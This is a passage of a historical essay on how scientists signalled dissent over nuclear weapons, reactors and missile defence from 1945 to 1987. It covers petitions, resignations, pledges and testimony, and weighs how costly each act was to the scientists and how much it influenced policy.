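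Officials also interpreted the scientists' views to suit themselves. In a poll at the Chicago laboratory, 15 percent favoured using the bomb in whatever way was militarily most effective, and 46 percent favoured a military demonstration in Japan, followed by a new chance to surrender. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who forwarded the petition, added these figures together and later wrote that 61 percent had supported using the bomb on Japan in a military setting. But the same 46 percent were also among the 72 percent who wanted some kind of demonstration before full use. The petitions were also open to selective reading because they combined different requests. American Diplomacy's *False Dissenters* (2001) argues that Compton misrepresented both the report and the petition as unconditional opposition to any atomic attack, which made them easier to dismiss.

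The signers seem to have risked little as long as they used official channels. After the war Gest received a certificate signed by Stimson, thanking him for his part in producing the bomb. Publishing the objections would have been riskier, because the cover of the Franck Report carried a warning under the Espionage Act.

The scientists might have failed even if officials had not held up their papers. Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the Navy and a member of the Interim Committee, dissented from its recommendation to give no warning. He left office on 1 July and put his case to Truman in person, with no more success than the petitioners. It is unclear whether he resigned in protest over the bomb. Truman later told an adviser that he had considered a demonstration and concluded that it would not be enough. Gest regrets that nobody showed Truman the petition but thinks that the project had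 too much momentum to stop by then. At most, the scientists got their proposal for a demonstration briefly onto the official agenda.

### Rotblat's unexplained departure

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had already taken a much costlier step by leaving the project. He had joined because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. In March 1944 he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. Late that year Rotblat learned that the Germans had abandoned their bomb programme, and he asked to leave. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once it became clear that Germany would not succeed.

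Rotblat says in *Rotblat Account* that when he asked to leave Los Alamos, the head of security there produced a thick dossier accusing him of planning to return to England and then parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Much of it was invented, and he could disprove it from the dates. The accusation was a cost of leaving, but not one he could have foreseen. He did knowingly give up his place in one of the most remarkable laboratories in the world.

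Security officers also forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official reason was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had not seen since leaving Poland in 1939. His colleagues gave him a farewell party, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, and he avoided discussing his departure for decades until a journal's editors pressed him to write about it. His departure was probably a costly signal, but almost nobody received it. His colleagues thought he was leaving because he was worried about his wife. The security officers, who knew he had another reason, suspected espionage. A sacrifice can make an audience more suspicious if spies would also be willing to make it.

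Rotblat says that most of his colleagues had no moral qualms about the work. Among those who did, some wanted to see whether the bomb would work or hoped that it would save American lives. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers, and they were probably the most likely to follow a colleague who left openly and explained why. Secrecy also kept scientists from learning facts that bore on their decisions. IEER's *Always the Target* reports that the American authorities had discussed Germany as a first target and apparently rejected it as early as May 1943, and that scientists at Los Alamos did not know this.

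Rotblat's departure changed no policy, because the project was too large for one physicist's absence to give him leverage. He also left before his colleagues in Chicago began to organise. His eventual influence came through the Pugwash conferences on nuclear weapons, which he helped to found. His accounts date from some forty years after the events, and the historian who interviewed him in 1989 was surprised that he had heard about the German programme as early as October 1944. Because of the cover story, contemporary documents probably did not record his reasons accurately.

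### The campaign for civilian control

After Hiroshima the scientists could speak more freely, and Congress had to decide who would control atomic energy. On 3 October 1945 Truman endorsed a bill named after Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson, which the War Department had helped to draft. The bill would have created a commission with sweeping powers over research and materials, let military officers hold the commission's top posts in some circumstances, and imposed heavy penalties for sharing information. May allowed one day of hearings, at which Groves and two leading science administrators supported the bill.

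Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* notes that Lawrence, Fermi and Oppenheimer also found the bill acceptable, though Oppenheimer had some misgivings. Opposition came mostly from less senior scientists in Chicago and Oak Ridge. So many of them protested that the House committee began to revise the bill, and May agreed to a second day of hearings on 18 October, at which Szilard testified. In November scientists founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists, with a small office in Washington and one secretary. The League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a labour federation, backed their campaign.

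Truman withdrew his support late in the year. On 20 December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill that put atomic energy under five full-time civilian commissioners, and an amended version became law in August 1946. The new Atomic Energy Commission took over from the Army on 1 January 1947.

The campaigners gave up time and annoyed Groves, but most of them risked little else. TIME's *The Guilty Men* reported that some talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown, which could have meant prosecution, but they won without a showdown. The scientists may also have had some leverage, because staff were leaving the wartime laboratories and officials could not run an atomic programme without physicists. A Nuclear Museum account quotes Fermi as saying that the problem was not that scientists would not work for the government but that they "cannot work for the government".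 But Fermi had accepted the May-Johnson bill, and the scientists' public arguments were mostly about how the bill would work.

Some of those arguments suited powerful people. The Chicago and Oak Ridge scientists complained that neither the proposed commission nor its administrator would answer to the president, which gave Truman his own reason to dislike the bill. John Snyder, who headed the Office of War Mobilization and Reconversion, sent him an analysis that criticised the bill for neglecting peaceful uses of atomic energy. McMahon, a new senator, gained the chairmanship of a special committee, and other legislators objected to May's rushed hearings. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* credits public pressure and the scientists' testimony with changing Truman's mind. The scientists probably deserve much of the credit for turning a routine bill into a public dispute,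 but without allies in the White House and the Senate they might have won only longer hearings.

Scientists also taught the senators nuclear physics. McMahon's committee spent much of November and December studying it, with the physicist Edward Condon as its adviser. Few legislators understood atomic energy, so those who could explain it had unusual access. *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) shows that one of the Franck Report's authors asked the Army in January 1946 to declassify it as part of the campaign. Army censors removed several purely political passages, including a sentence that seems to have warned that other nations might see America as "a nascent Germany".

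The scientists' campaign began partly as a defence of open research, but it helped to produce one of the strictest secrecy laws in American history. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* says that the McMahon bill initially reflected the scientists' views. Senators then added a committee to represent the armed forces and, after news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, tightened the rules on secrecy. Under the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* as passed, anyone who disclosed restricted data in order to injure the United States could face execution.

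Civilian control was a binding rule, and much of it lasted. A civilian department still develops and builds American nuclear weapons, but civilians did not keep control of the finished weapons. *Atomic Shield*, the Commission's official history (Hewlett and Duncan, 1972), records a break in civilian custody during the Korean War, and the military later took over the stockpile. Some campaigners had lost patience by 1948, when Louis Ridenour, a scientist who had worked for the McMahon bill, complained to the Commission's chairman that the Commission was too afraid of offending conservatives in Congress and the armed forces.

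Szilard and several of his colleagues failed to influence policy in July 1945 but succeeded within months, using much the same cheap signals. They succeeded the second time because by October the public knew about the bomb, Congress was still undecided, and the scientists had allies whom they could not have approached while the project was secret.

### Advice against the hydrogen bomb

The 1946 act gave scientists a formal role by creating a General Advisory Committee to the Commission. Oppenheimer became its chairman. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, and the Commission asked the committee whether to start an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, a weapon that could be hundreds of times more powerful.

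The eight committee members who met on 29 and 30 October, including Fermi, all advised against developing the hydrogen bomb. Six, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, thought the United States should never build such a weapon, because its destructive power had no natural limit and it could become an instrument of genocide. Fermi and Isidor Rabi thought it evil in any light and suggested inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. The committee also estimated that a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. This candid estimate gave supporters of the bomb a reason to fear that Soviet scientists could do the same.

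The members had given their advice in secret, to officials who had asked for it, and they expected no punishment. Three of the five commissioners opposed an all-out programme. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted the bomb, as did Teller, Lawrence and McMahon, who now chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy. In November Senator Johnson, the sponsor of the defeated 1945 bill, revealed the debate on television, which made it harder for Truman to refuse. On 31 January 1950 Truman met the three officials he had asked to study the question. He asked whether the Russians could build the weapon, was told that they could, and ended the meeting after about seven minutes. That day he announced that work would continue.

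The advice had brought the question to the president, and a special committee had spent weeks on it, so the advice reached the second level of policy effect. The Soviet test largely explains why it got no further, since the advisers were asking Truman to show restraint just after the United States had lost its atomic monopoly. The advisers had unusually good access and expertise, but many of the people they advised disagreed with them about what would make the country safe. In Crawford and Sobel's model of cheap talk, that kind of disagreement weakens advice.

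Resigning might have helped. Oppenheimer later testified that the secretary of state, Dean Acheson, had asked him and Conant not to resign or make a public statement, evidently because Acheson thought a resignation could cause trouble. But Truman had already decided by then. A joint threat to resign before the decision, which Clark considers the strongest form of protest resignation, might have been more effective. Resigning would also have ended the members' influence over everything else on which they advised the Commission.

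A few days after the announcement, twelve physicists, including Hans Bethe, publicly urged the government to promise never to use the hydrogen bomb first, but it made no such promise. Bethe had turned down an invitation from Teller to work on the weapon full time, but he joined the effort after war broke out in Korea. He had sacrificed little by refusing or by changing his mind. An official who had treated his refusal as a lasting commitment in early 1950 would have been wrong within about a year.

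### The hearing of 1954

In December 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance. Nichols, who had forwarded Szilard's petition as a colonel in 1945, was now the Commission's general manager and signed the letter of charges. Most of the charges concerned Oppenheimer's links with communists before and during the war, which officials had known about for years. One concerned his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

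A three-member board heard evidence in April and May 1954. It found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, and the majority called his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. In June, the day before his consulting contract was due to expire, the commissioners upheld the result by four votes to one, citing his character and associations but not his advice on the bomb. Henry Smyth, who had written the official account of the wartime project, dissented.

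Oppenheimer's loss of his security clearance is poor evidence of how strongly he had felt about the hydrogen bomb. When he advised against the bomb in 1949, he could hardly have expected to lose his clearance for it, although he knew that his past made him vulnerable. The penalty did show how the government of 1954 might treat an adviser who had opposed a popular weapon.

Oppenheimer did later make a choice that knowingly risked having his private life exposed. Lewis Strauss, the Commission's chairman, had given him the chance to give up his consultancy quietly. He refused because that would have meant accepting that he was unfit to serve, and he chose a hearing, which did expose his private life. This was a costly signal, but mainly of what he thought about his own loyalty and fitness. He might have made the same choice even if he had changed his mind about the hydrogen bomb.

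The case made dissent look riskier to other advisers. This should have made any objection they still voiced more convincing, and their silence less reassuring. Suppose that an adviser is as likely to be worried about a weapon as not, and that only worried advisers ever object. If four in five worried advisers speak up, the chance that a silent adviser is worried is 17 percent. If fear cuts the share who speak up to one in five, that chance is 44 percent, only slightly below the 50 percent an official would assume before listening for objections.

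It is hard to measure how far fear silenced scientists, because advice that people decide not to give leaves few records. Hundreds of scientists, many at Los Alamos, still signed protests against the decision to revoke Oppenheimer's clearance, and some of his defenders at the hearing continued to advise the government. Speaking against Oppenheimer also had consequences. Many physicists shunned Teller for years after he testified that he would prefer to see the country's vital interests in hands that he understood better.

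In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, the US energy secretary vacated the 1954 decision against him, citing flaws in the process. While it stood, the decision most threatened scientists who needed a clearance for their work. University scientists who had never had one could criticise nuclear policy without losing access to secrets, though they also had less inside knowledge to offer.

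## Fallout, reactors and missile defence, 1957 to 1987

Scientists could study fallout, the radioactive dust that nuclear tests scatter, without a security clearance. In March 1954, a few weeks before Oppenheimer's hearing began, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test landed on a Japanese fishing boat. University laboratories were soon finding traces of fallout in rain, soil and milk. Over the next three decades, scientists publicly objected to atmospheric tests, nuclear reactors and missile defences. On each issue, some signed statements or testified, while others resigned or refused work.

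### A refusal in Göttingen and a petition to the United Nations

In early April 1957 the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, described tactical nuclear weapons as little more than improved artillery. His government wanted them for its new army. On 12 April eighteen leading nuclear scientists, including Otto Hahn, Werner Heisenberg and Max Born, publicly pointed out that one tactical weapon would have an effect similar to the Hiroshima bomb's. Some of them had already written privately to the authorities, according to the text in the University of Göttingen's *The Manifesto*. They wanted West Germany to do without nuclear weapons, and they said in *Göttingen Declaration* (Bopp, Born and colleagues, 1957) that none of them would take part in producing, testing or using any.

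The eighteen's refusal was less costly than it sounds. In 1954 West Germany had promised its allies not to make nuclear weapons on its own soil, so nobody was offering its physicists jobs in a bomb programme. The Spectator's *Adenauer and the Gottingen Veto* (1957) took the refusal as a hint about what the signers would do if that changed. They also promised to keep working on peaceful atomic energy, where their careers lay. Several had worked on uranium for the Nazi government, and a public refusal may have helped them distance themselves from that work. Lorenz's doctoral thesis on the group treats the manifesto partly as public relations for nuclear physics and finds that the signers acted together for different reasons.

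The refusal also gave them no leverage, because Adenauer wanted American weapons, whose warheads would stay in American custody, and he didn't need German physicists to get them. He was furious and met several of the signers within a week, but he did not change his policy. In September his party won just over half the vote and an absolute majority of seats, and the following March parliament voted to equip the army for nuclear weapons within the Western alliance.

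The eighteen won attention at home and abroad and got the issue debated in parliament. West Germany never built its own bomb. *Science and the Military*, a 1980s activist magazine from Science for the People, says that the protest "completely killed the program", but West Germany's 1954 promise not to build one and its dependence on the United States explain the outcome better.

In 1957 Linus Pauling, an American chemist who had won a Nobel Prize, began asking American scientists to sign an appeal for a ban on nuclear tests. According to the National Library of Medicine, President Dwight Eisenhower complained of scientists who seemed to be "out of their own field of competence". Pauling then sought signatures from abroad, and on 15 January 1958 he gave the United Nations a petition signed by 9,235 scientists. The total later reached 11,021, from 49 countries.

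Most people gave up almost nothing by signing, and for some, signing may have been easier than refusing. Of the original signers, 3,769 lived in socialist countries, whose governments already favoured a test ban. An American official reasoning like the leader in Lohmann's model of protest would have counted only the other 5,466, of whom 2,875 were American. The petition was also vague about inspections, the issue that most divided the two governments. Time complained that it did not mention them, and that Pauling treated the genetic harm from fallout as certain while scientists were still arguing about it.

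Pauling ran much larger risks than the people who signed. In June 1960 a Senate subcommittee on internal security asked him who had helped to gather the signatures. He refused to say, because he thought the subcommittee would use the names for reprisals (*Anti-Test Campaign*). Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Linus Carl Pauling* (1960) notes that he could have gone to jail for contempt of Congress. The senators never cited him for contempt, but in 1961 they accused him of a "consistent pro-Soviet bias", according to The Press' *Pro-Soviet Bias* (1961). His campaign had also forced him out as head of chemistry at the California Institute of Technology, according to a Danish peace group's chronology, Det danske Fredsakademi's *Kronologi over fredssagen og international politik 13. januar 1958*. The chronology is a weak source for why he left, but he did give up the post in 1958.

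His refusal in 1960 was a costly signal, mainly of loyalty to his helpers. It came more than two years after the petition, so it could not have made the petition more persuasive when Eisenhower was deciding whether to stop testing.

### How the atmospheric test ban came about

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in the autumn of 1958. Pauling's petition had helped to keep fallout in the news, but the advice reaching Eisenhower had also changed. In June 1957 Lawrence and Teller had told him that more tests would lead to bombs with almost no fallout. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite that October, he brought a new President's Science Advisory Committee into the White House. In the spring of 1958 its members advised him that a test ban would on balance favour the United States. That summer Western and Soviet-bloc experts met in Geneva and agreed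 that a network of about 180 monitoring stations could detect most tests. Eisenhower was already looking for an agreement, and their finding gave him reason to think he could enforce one.

The pause was a stated commitment that lasted until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. Meanwhile, negotiators had got stuck on underground explosions, which could look like earthquakes on instruments. The Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, but Soviet leaders regarded inspectors as spies.

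Members of the Pugwash conferences tried to solve this problem. These private meetings began in 1957, when 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in the Canadian village of Pugwash. Rotblat, who had left the bomb project in 1944, was one of the founders. In September 1962 American and Soviet participants proposed sealed, automatic earthquake detectors that would reduce the need for inspectors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, adopted the idea that December and offered Kennedy three such stations and two or three inspections a year, but Kennedy's government wanted at least seven inspections. The scientists had got a technical proposal to both leaders within three months without giving up anything, but they could not resolve the political disagreement.

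The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to war and given both leaders a reason to want some agreement, but talks on inspections failed again in early 1963. Khrushchev broke the deadlock on 2 July by accepting a ban that left out underground tests and so needed no inspectors. He had rejected versions of this from American presidents in 1959, 1961 and 1962. The missile crisis and his worsening quarrel with China are both possible explanations for the change, and neither has much to do with scientists' petitions in the West.

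Scientists had more influence on why Americans wanted this particular ban. From 1958 volunteers and university scientists in St Louis asked parents to send in their children's baby teeth so a laboratory could measure strontium-90, a radioactive substance from fallout that the body stores much as it stores calcium. According to PeaceVoice's *Baby teeth collected six decades ago will reveal the damage*, the results went to Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, and Kennedy was already seeking a treaty. When he announced the agreement in July 1963, he spoke of children with "cancer in their bones". The physician Eric Reiss then presented the tooth data to the Senate to support ratification.

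Some accounts give the survey too much credit. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland* mentions the survey's most striking finding, that St Louis children born in 1963 had about 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as those born in 1950. But children start to lose their baby teeth at about six, so nobody in the 1963 debate could have known this. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *St. Louis Baby Tooth* project page says that Kennedy cited the findings, but the passage usually quoted from his speech is about cancer and does not mention teeth. The data gave parents and senators a measurement that other laboratories could check, which was probably more useful than another list of names, but it did not start the negotiations.

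The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, over Teller's objections. The treaty is a clear case of a lasting rule, and almost every scientist who helped bring it about used cheap signals, private advice or published data. It also fell short of the end to all testing that Pauling had asked for. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it, all of the later ones underground. The campaign's focus on fallout had made it easier for governments to solve that problem and keep developing weapons.

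### Three engineers and a ballot measure

Public worry about radiation shifted to nuclear power as utilities ordered dozens of reactors. In January 1975 more than thirty prominent scientists, including Bethe, declared that the United States had no reasonable alternative to nuclear energy. That August the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), delivered a warning about reactor safety and waste with some 2,300 signatures. Congress could therefore cite scientists on either side when, in December, it renewed the law that limited the industry's liability for accidents.

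On 2 February 1976 three engineering managers resigned from General Electric's nuclear division in San Jose, California, saying that reactors were too dangerous. Dale Bridenbaugh, Richard Hubbard and Gregory Minor had families to support and more than fifty years of combined experience. Two weeks later they testified to Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. They described specific weaknesses, including that one of the company's containment designs, the Mark I, might not withstand the forces of a serious accident. Bridenbaugh had worked on that problem.

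The three engineers had given up secure careers in an industry that was unlikely to take them back, which was good evidence that they meant what they said. But all three had ties to a spiritual movement in California whose members were campaigning against nuclear power, and the industry's defenders suggested that the movement had shaped their views. The engineers could have been sincere and still have resigned because of a general conviction about nuclear energy, which would make the resignations weaker evidence about any particular reactor. Their technical testimony could be checked whatever their motives, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal safety agency, replied that it already knew about the problems.

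That reply was largely accurate for the Mark I, because General Electric had told the agency in 1975 about forces the original design had left out. Utilities eventually strengthened the containments, but the work had begun before the engineers left. The resignations drew national attention and a congressional hearing, but no change in federal rules can be attributed to them.

California did adopt a binding rule that year. Campaigners had already gathered enough signatures to put Proposition 15 on the 8 June ballot. It would have forced existing plants to cut their output unless Congress removed the limit on liability and two thirds of each house of the state legislature accepted the plants' safety and waste systems. The engineers joined the campaign for it, but voters rejected it by about two to one, and similar measures failed in six other states in November.

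But days before the June vote, Governor Jerry Brown signed three milder bills. The most important barred new reactors in California until the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of high-level waste permanently. An assembly committee had held long hearings on nuclear power in late 1975, before any of the engineers resigned, and its chairman, Charles Warren, offered the bills as a moderate alternative to the ballot measure. The hearings and the risk that voters would pass something stricter gave legislators two reasons to act that did not depend on the engineers. The resignations may have made that risk look larger, but the lopsided result suggests that they persuaded few voters.

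The US Supreme Court upheld the waste law in 1983, accepting California's argument that it was about the economics of building plants with nowhere to send their waste. A state rule on radiation safety would have intruded on federal authority. The law therefore survived on economic grounds, although the engineers had resigned over safety. They set up a consulting firm and continued to advise states and citizens' groups about reactors, so some of their influence came from their expertise after they resigned.

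### Testimony on missile defence in 1969

The first American plans for a large missile defence relied on nuclear-armed rockets to destroy incoming warheads. In 1967 the government announced a system called Sentinel, with some launch sites near big cities. Physicists from the Argonne laboratory, outside Chicago, explained to suburban residents what the Army planned to put near their homes. Protests followed there and around Boston and Seattle. In March 1969 President Nixon moved the planned defences away from the cities, to protect missile silos, and renamed the system Safeguard.

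In the spring of 1969, physicists and former presidential science advisers, including Bethe, Killian and York, testified against the Safeguard missile defence system before Senate committees. Their main technical objections were that the system depended on a few large radars, which an attacker could destroy or blind, and that decoys costing much less than an interceptor could exhaust the defence. On 6 August the Senate split 50 to 50 on an amendment to stop Safeguard, and the vice president's vote helped to defeat it. Senators had seldom come so close to rejecting a major weapon that a president wanted.

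The witnesses risked little individually, since most had university posts and established reputations. But Nixon resented advisers who publicly opposed him on missile defence and on a planned supersonic airliner, and in 1973 he abolished the President's Science Advisory Committee. Scientists who had never testified lost their access too. The witnesses could hardly have foreseen this in 1969, so they did not knowingly sacrifice the committee by testifying.

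The witnesses also made some mistakes. In 1971 the Operations Research Society of America reviewed the public debate at the request of a leading supporter of Safeguard. It criticised several opponents for poor calculations of how many American missiles would survive a Soviet attack. Experts could find such mistakes because the witnesses had stated their assumptions, and this mattered more than what the witnesses had at stake.

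The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which held for thirty years, limited each superpower to two defended sites, later reduced to one. George Brown, a California congressman quoted by Science for the People, said scientists' opposition had led to the treaty. Scientists had certainly helped make senators sceptical of large defences. But the Vietnam War had made Congress warier of military spending, homeowners had forced the first change of plan, and both governments wanted to limit an expensive race. Nixon's officials also argued that Safeguard gave them something to trade. If they were right, the scientists' narrow failure to stop Safeguard also contributed to the treaty.

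### What it cost to refuse Star Wars money

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete" with a new kind of missile defence. The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, funded research on lasers, particle beams and interceptors in space. James Ionson, an SDI official, set out to recruit universities. In March 1985, according to Physics Today's *Star Wars and the debate among physicists*, he said that academic participation would add "prestige and credibility" and influence Congress to be more generous. The president of MIT objected that this would use universities as political instruments.

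In the summer of 1985 Lisbeth Gronlund, David Wright, John Kogut and Michael Weissman, physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois, began circulating a pledge "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". According to the version kept by the American Physical Society, researchers who took the money would lend their institutions' names to the programme. By May 1986 some 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. The organisers later counted more than 7,000 American signatories, including 57 percent of the faculty in the twenty top-rated physics departments.

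How much a signer gave up depended on their chance of getting an SDI grant. Suppose a grant was worth $100,000 a year. A theorist with a one percent chance of ever applying for one and getting it gave up an expected $1,000 a year, while a laser specialist with a 40 percent chance gave up $40,000. If nine in ten signers resembled the theorist and the rest resembled the specialist, the average was $4,900. A legislator who saw only the total number of signers could not tell which of them had given up more.

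The scientists who actually signed seem to have tended to be those who gave up little by doing so. At Princeton 42 of 56 senior physicists had signed by October 1985, but so had 25 of 42 mathematicians (*Scientists vow to spurn ‘star wars’*), few of whom would have worked on lasers anyway. Physics Today found that 53 of 73 physicists at Illinois had signed, but that the drive had less success among engineers. At Cornell the most likely applicants for SDI contracts were electrical engineers who worked on microwaves, devices and particle beams, and up to a quarter of that department's faculty had shown some interest. *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus* describes one Cornell electrical engineer who used SDI money to grow semiconductor crystals. Simon Worden, an aide to the head of the SDI programme, made the same point in 1986, saying that very little of its research was basic science and that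 few engineers had signed.

The pledge became riskier after the first people had signed it. In 1985 the director of an Army laboratory at Illinois ordered his staff to end joint projects with opponents of SDI. The next year Donald Hicks, the Pentagon's research chief, said that scientists were free to criticise and that he was also free "not to give the money". Since the Pentagon paid for much other physics and engineering, his remark threatened even signers who had never wanted an SDI grant. The laboratory director withdrew his order under criticism, and the Pentagon said that Hicks had not been stating its policy. Still, someone who signed after hearing Hicks could expect a greater risk than someone who had signed the summer before, and the lists of signers did not distinguish between them.

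Staff in government and industrial laboratories had the most to lose by refusing SDI work, because their managers assigned it. They instead wrote a letter asking Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research. Pierre Hohenberg, a physicist at Bell Laboratories who helped to start the letter, explained that a pledge not to work on SDI would have been "the same as saying you want to quit your job". About 2,100 people from more than 130 laboratories signed. The letter may well have been better evidence than the pledge made by professors who risked little, because its signers were closest to weapons research, knew more about the subject and were criticising a programme that might pay their salaries.

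Answering an opinion poll took even less commitment. The Union of Concerned Scientists paid a polling firm to interview 549 physicists chosen at random from the American Physical Society's membership. They thought SDI was a step in the wrong direction by 54 percent to 29, and 62 percent opposed deploying it, yet 77 percent favoured basic laboratory research on it. A legislator who knew only about the pledge might have concluded that most physicists opposed the research as well. The random sample also avoided the self-selection that affects any list of signatories. A retired physicist surveyed the National Academy of Sciences by post the same spring, announcing his own opposition at the start. He received 461 replies against the programme and 20 for it, but only 36 percent of those he wrote to replied.

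The pledge did not leave the programme short of academic researchers. Robert Krinsky's figures in the same issue of Science for the People show that SDI funding to universities, in constant dollars, rose from $24 million in 1985 to $133 million in 1986, then fell to $101 million in 1987. Ionson remarked that "two second-rate scientists are as good as one first-rate one". The pledge was more effective as a political signal. The SDI office insisted in October 1987 that there had been "absolutely no impact", but a year earlier its director, General James Abrahamson, had said that the signature drive was "having a lot of impact" and that he would have liked many of the signers on his side. His admission is stronger evidence than the organisers' enthusiasm because it went against his own interest, but he was talking about reputation, not about any decision.

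### Parnas resigns from the computing panel

David Parnas, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, had more direct knowledge of the programme than most who signed the pledge. He belonged to a small panel advising the SDI office on the computers that would run a battle in space. He resigned on 28 June 1985, and the Los Angeles Times article *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel* called him the first scientist known to have quit after being hired by the office.

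The panel paid $1,000 a day, so twenty more days would have earned Parnas $20,000, a real loss but a modest one for a professor who kept his job. His earlier work was more telling. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) wrote that he had never objected to military research and had spent more than eight years on software for military aircraft, so an audience could not easily dismiss him as an opponent of all weapons.

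He sent eight short essays with his letter, and in one he explained why engineers can trust a bridge more than a large program. A small change in the load on a bridge causes a small change in the strain, so engineers can test a limited number of loads and infer what happens in between. A program can be in an enormous number of states, and a tiny change in its input may make it follow a path that nobody has tested. Programmers cope by testing software under realistic conditions and repairing it in use. SDI's software would have to distinguish warheads from decoys it had never encountered, over a network under attack, in a war too short for repairs, and its first realistic test would be that war. Parnas concluded that nobody could ever have good reason to trust it.

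Readers could assess this argument without knowing about his fee. The resignation probably brought it to their attention. The New York Times' *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (1985) led with his departure, and eight essays from a serving panellist would hardly have made the news. Rasmusen's lobbyist bears a cost for much the same reason, to get someone to look into the claim.

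The panellists who stayed had a different kind of influence. One of them, Charles Seitz, told the Los Angeles Times that he was not convinced either way. In December 1985 they reported that reliable software might be feasible if designers gave up tight central control and let parts of the system fight independently, and later designs moved some way in that direction. Parnas thought the whole task hopeless, so he could not honestly have made that recommendation, and resigning suited his view better than staying to advise.

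Computer scientists never settled the matter. *Speaking as scientists*, a study of physicists and computing professionals, finds that the physicists reached some consensus by appealing to natural laws, while the computing professionals remained divided between theory and practice. Parnas's worry reached Congress's analysts. In May 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment found a significant probability that software problems would make the system fail catastrophically. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* reports this finding but disputes it.

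Roy Woodruff lost more by resigning, but his resignation got less notice at first. He managed research on X-ray lasers at the Livermore weapons laboratory and gave up that post in October 1985 because Teller and a colleague had sent senior officials accounts of the research that he considered overly optimistic and technically incorrect. He says the laboratory then downgraded him to an entry-level analyst's job. He had raised the matter inside the laboratory, and the public heard little about it until 1987.

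### The physicists' study, budgets and plans

The American Physical Society had taken a slower route, a study of directed-energy weapons (lasers and particle beams) that its council authorised in November 1983. The Pentagon agreed to give the study group classified information. Nicolaas Bloembergen, who had won a Nobel Prize for work on lasers, and Kumar Patel, who had invented the carbon dioxide laser, led the group. Meanwhile, the council avoided taking sides. When a Cornell physicist proposed in January 1986 that it publicly call a perfect shield a hoax, the council referred the question to a committee, according to Physics Today's *APS and SDI* (1986).

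The group's access came with a classification review that delayed its study. The group submitted what it considered an unclassified text in September 1986, and in December the SDI office told it that about half was secret. The two sides went through more than 800 typed pages paragraph by paragraph, and the study came out on 23 April 1987, seven months after submission and a year later than the group had first expected (Physics Today's *APS releases report on directed-energy weapons*). It found that even in the best circumstances, a decade or more of intensive research would be needed just to learn whether directed-energy weapons could work. The group's members gave up a good deal of time over a year and a half, but nobody had to resign or refuse anything.

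Supporters of SDI attacked the study at once. Gregory Canavan, of the Los Alamos laboratory, found a mistake in the summary, which put chemical lasers a factor of 100 below the necessary power when the published data implied a factor of 20. According to Physics Today (1987), the authors originally used the right number, but SDI officials changed it during the security review. The officials later relented, and the authors then forgot to correct the summary. Holmes (1987), in *Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed*, objected that a study confined to beams could not support conclusions about the whole programme. These objections concerned physics and scope, and neither overturned the main finding. The SDI office thought the study important enough to issue a 50-page compilation of responses.

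Congress controlled the money, and its votes give the best test of what any of this did.

| Budget year | Requested | Approved | Cut | Scientists' acts before the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | $1.8 billion | $1.4 billion | about a fifth | Early criticism only |
| 1986 | $3.7 billion | $2.8 billion | about a quarter | Parnas resigns; pledge begins |
| 1987 | $5.35 billion | $3.5 billion | about a third | Pledge spreads; laboratory letter |
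| 1988 | $5.8 billion | $3.9 billion or less | about a third | Physical Society study |

The last two requests, from Physics Today (1987) and the Congressional Budget Office (1987), include the Energy Department's share. The final figure is a forecast from The Scientist's *The SDI Quick Fix Is Fading Fast*. Earlier totals cover only the Pentagon, so the percentages are approximate.

Congress was already cutting SDI funding requests before anyone signed a pledge. The cuts deepened while the pledge and the laboratory letter were circulating, which fits the organisers' account, but a December 1985 law also forced Congress to reduce the deficit, and total military spending stopped growing. The Physical Society's study had no visible effect on the size of the cut. In June 1987 both houses already intended to cut at least $2 billion from the request. SDI spending still rose every year in the table,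 so the scientists at most slowed its growth.

Senator Bennett Johnston, one of SDI's main critics, said that scientists had torn "the veil of hype" from it. He and another senator had sent the laboratory letter to their colleagues, remarking that it would have been far easier for the signers to say nothing. They were treating the small risk the signers took as evidence of sincerity. A Senate aide attributed the effect to the accumulation of statements, some from people who refused to work on SDI and others from people who worked on it and were worried.

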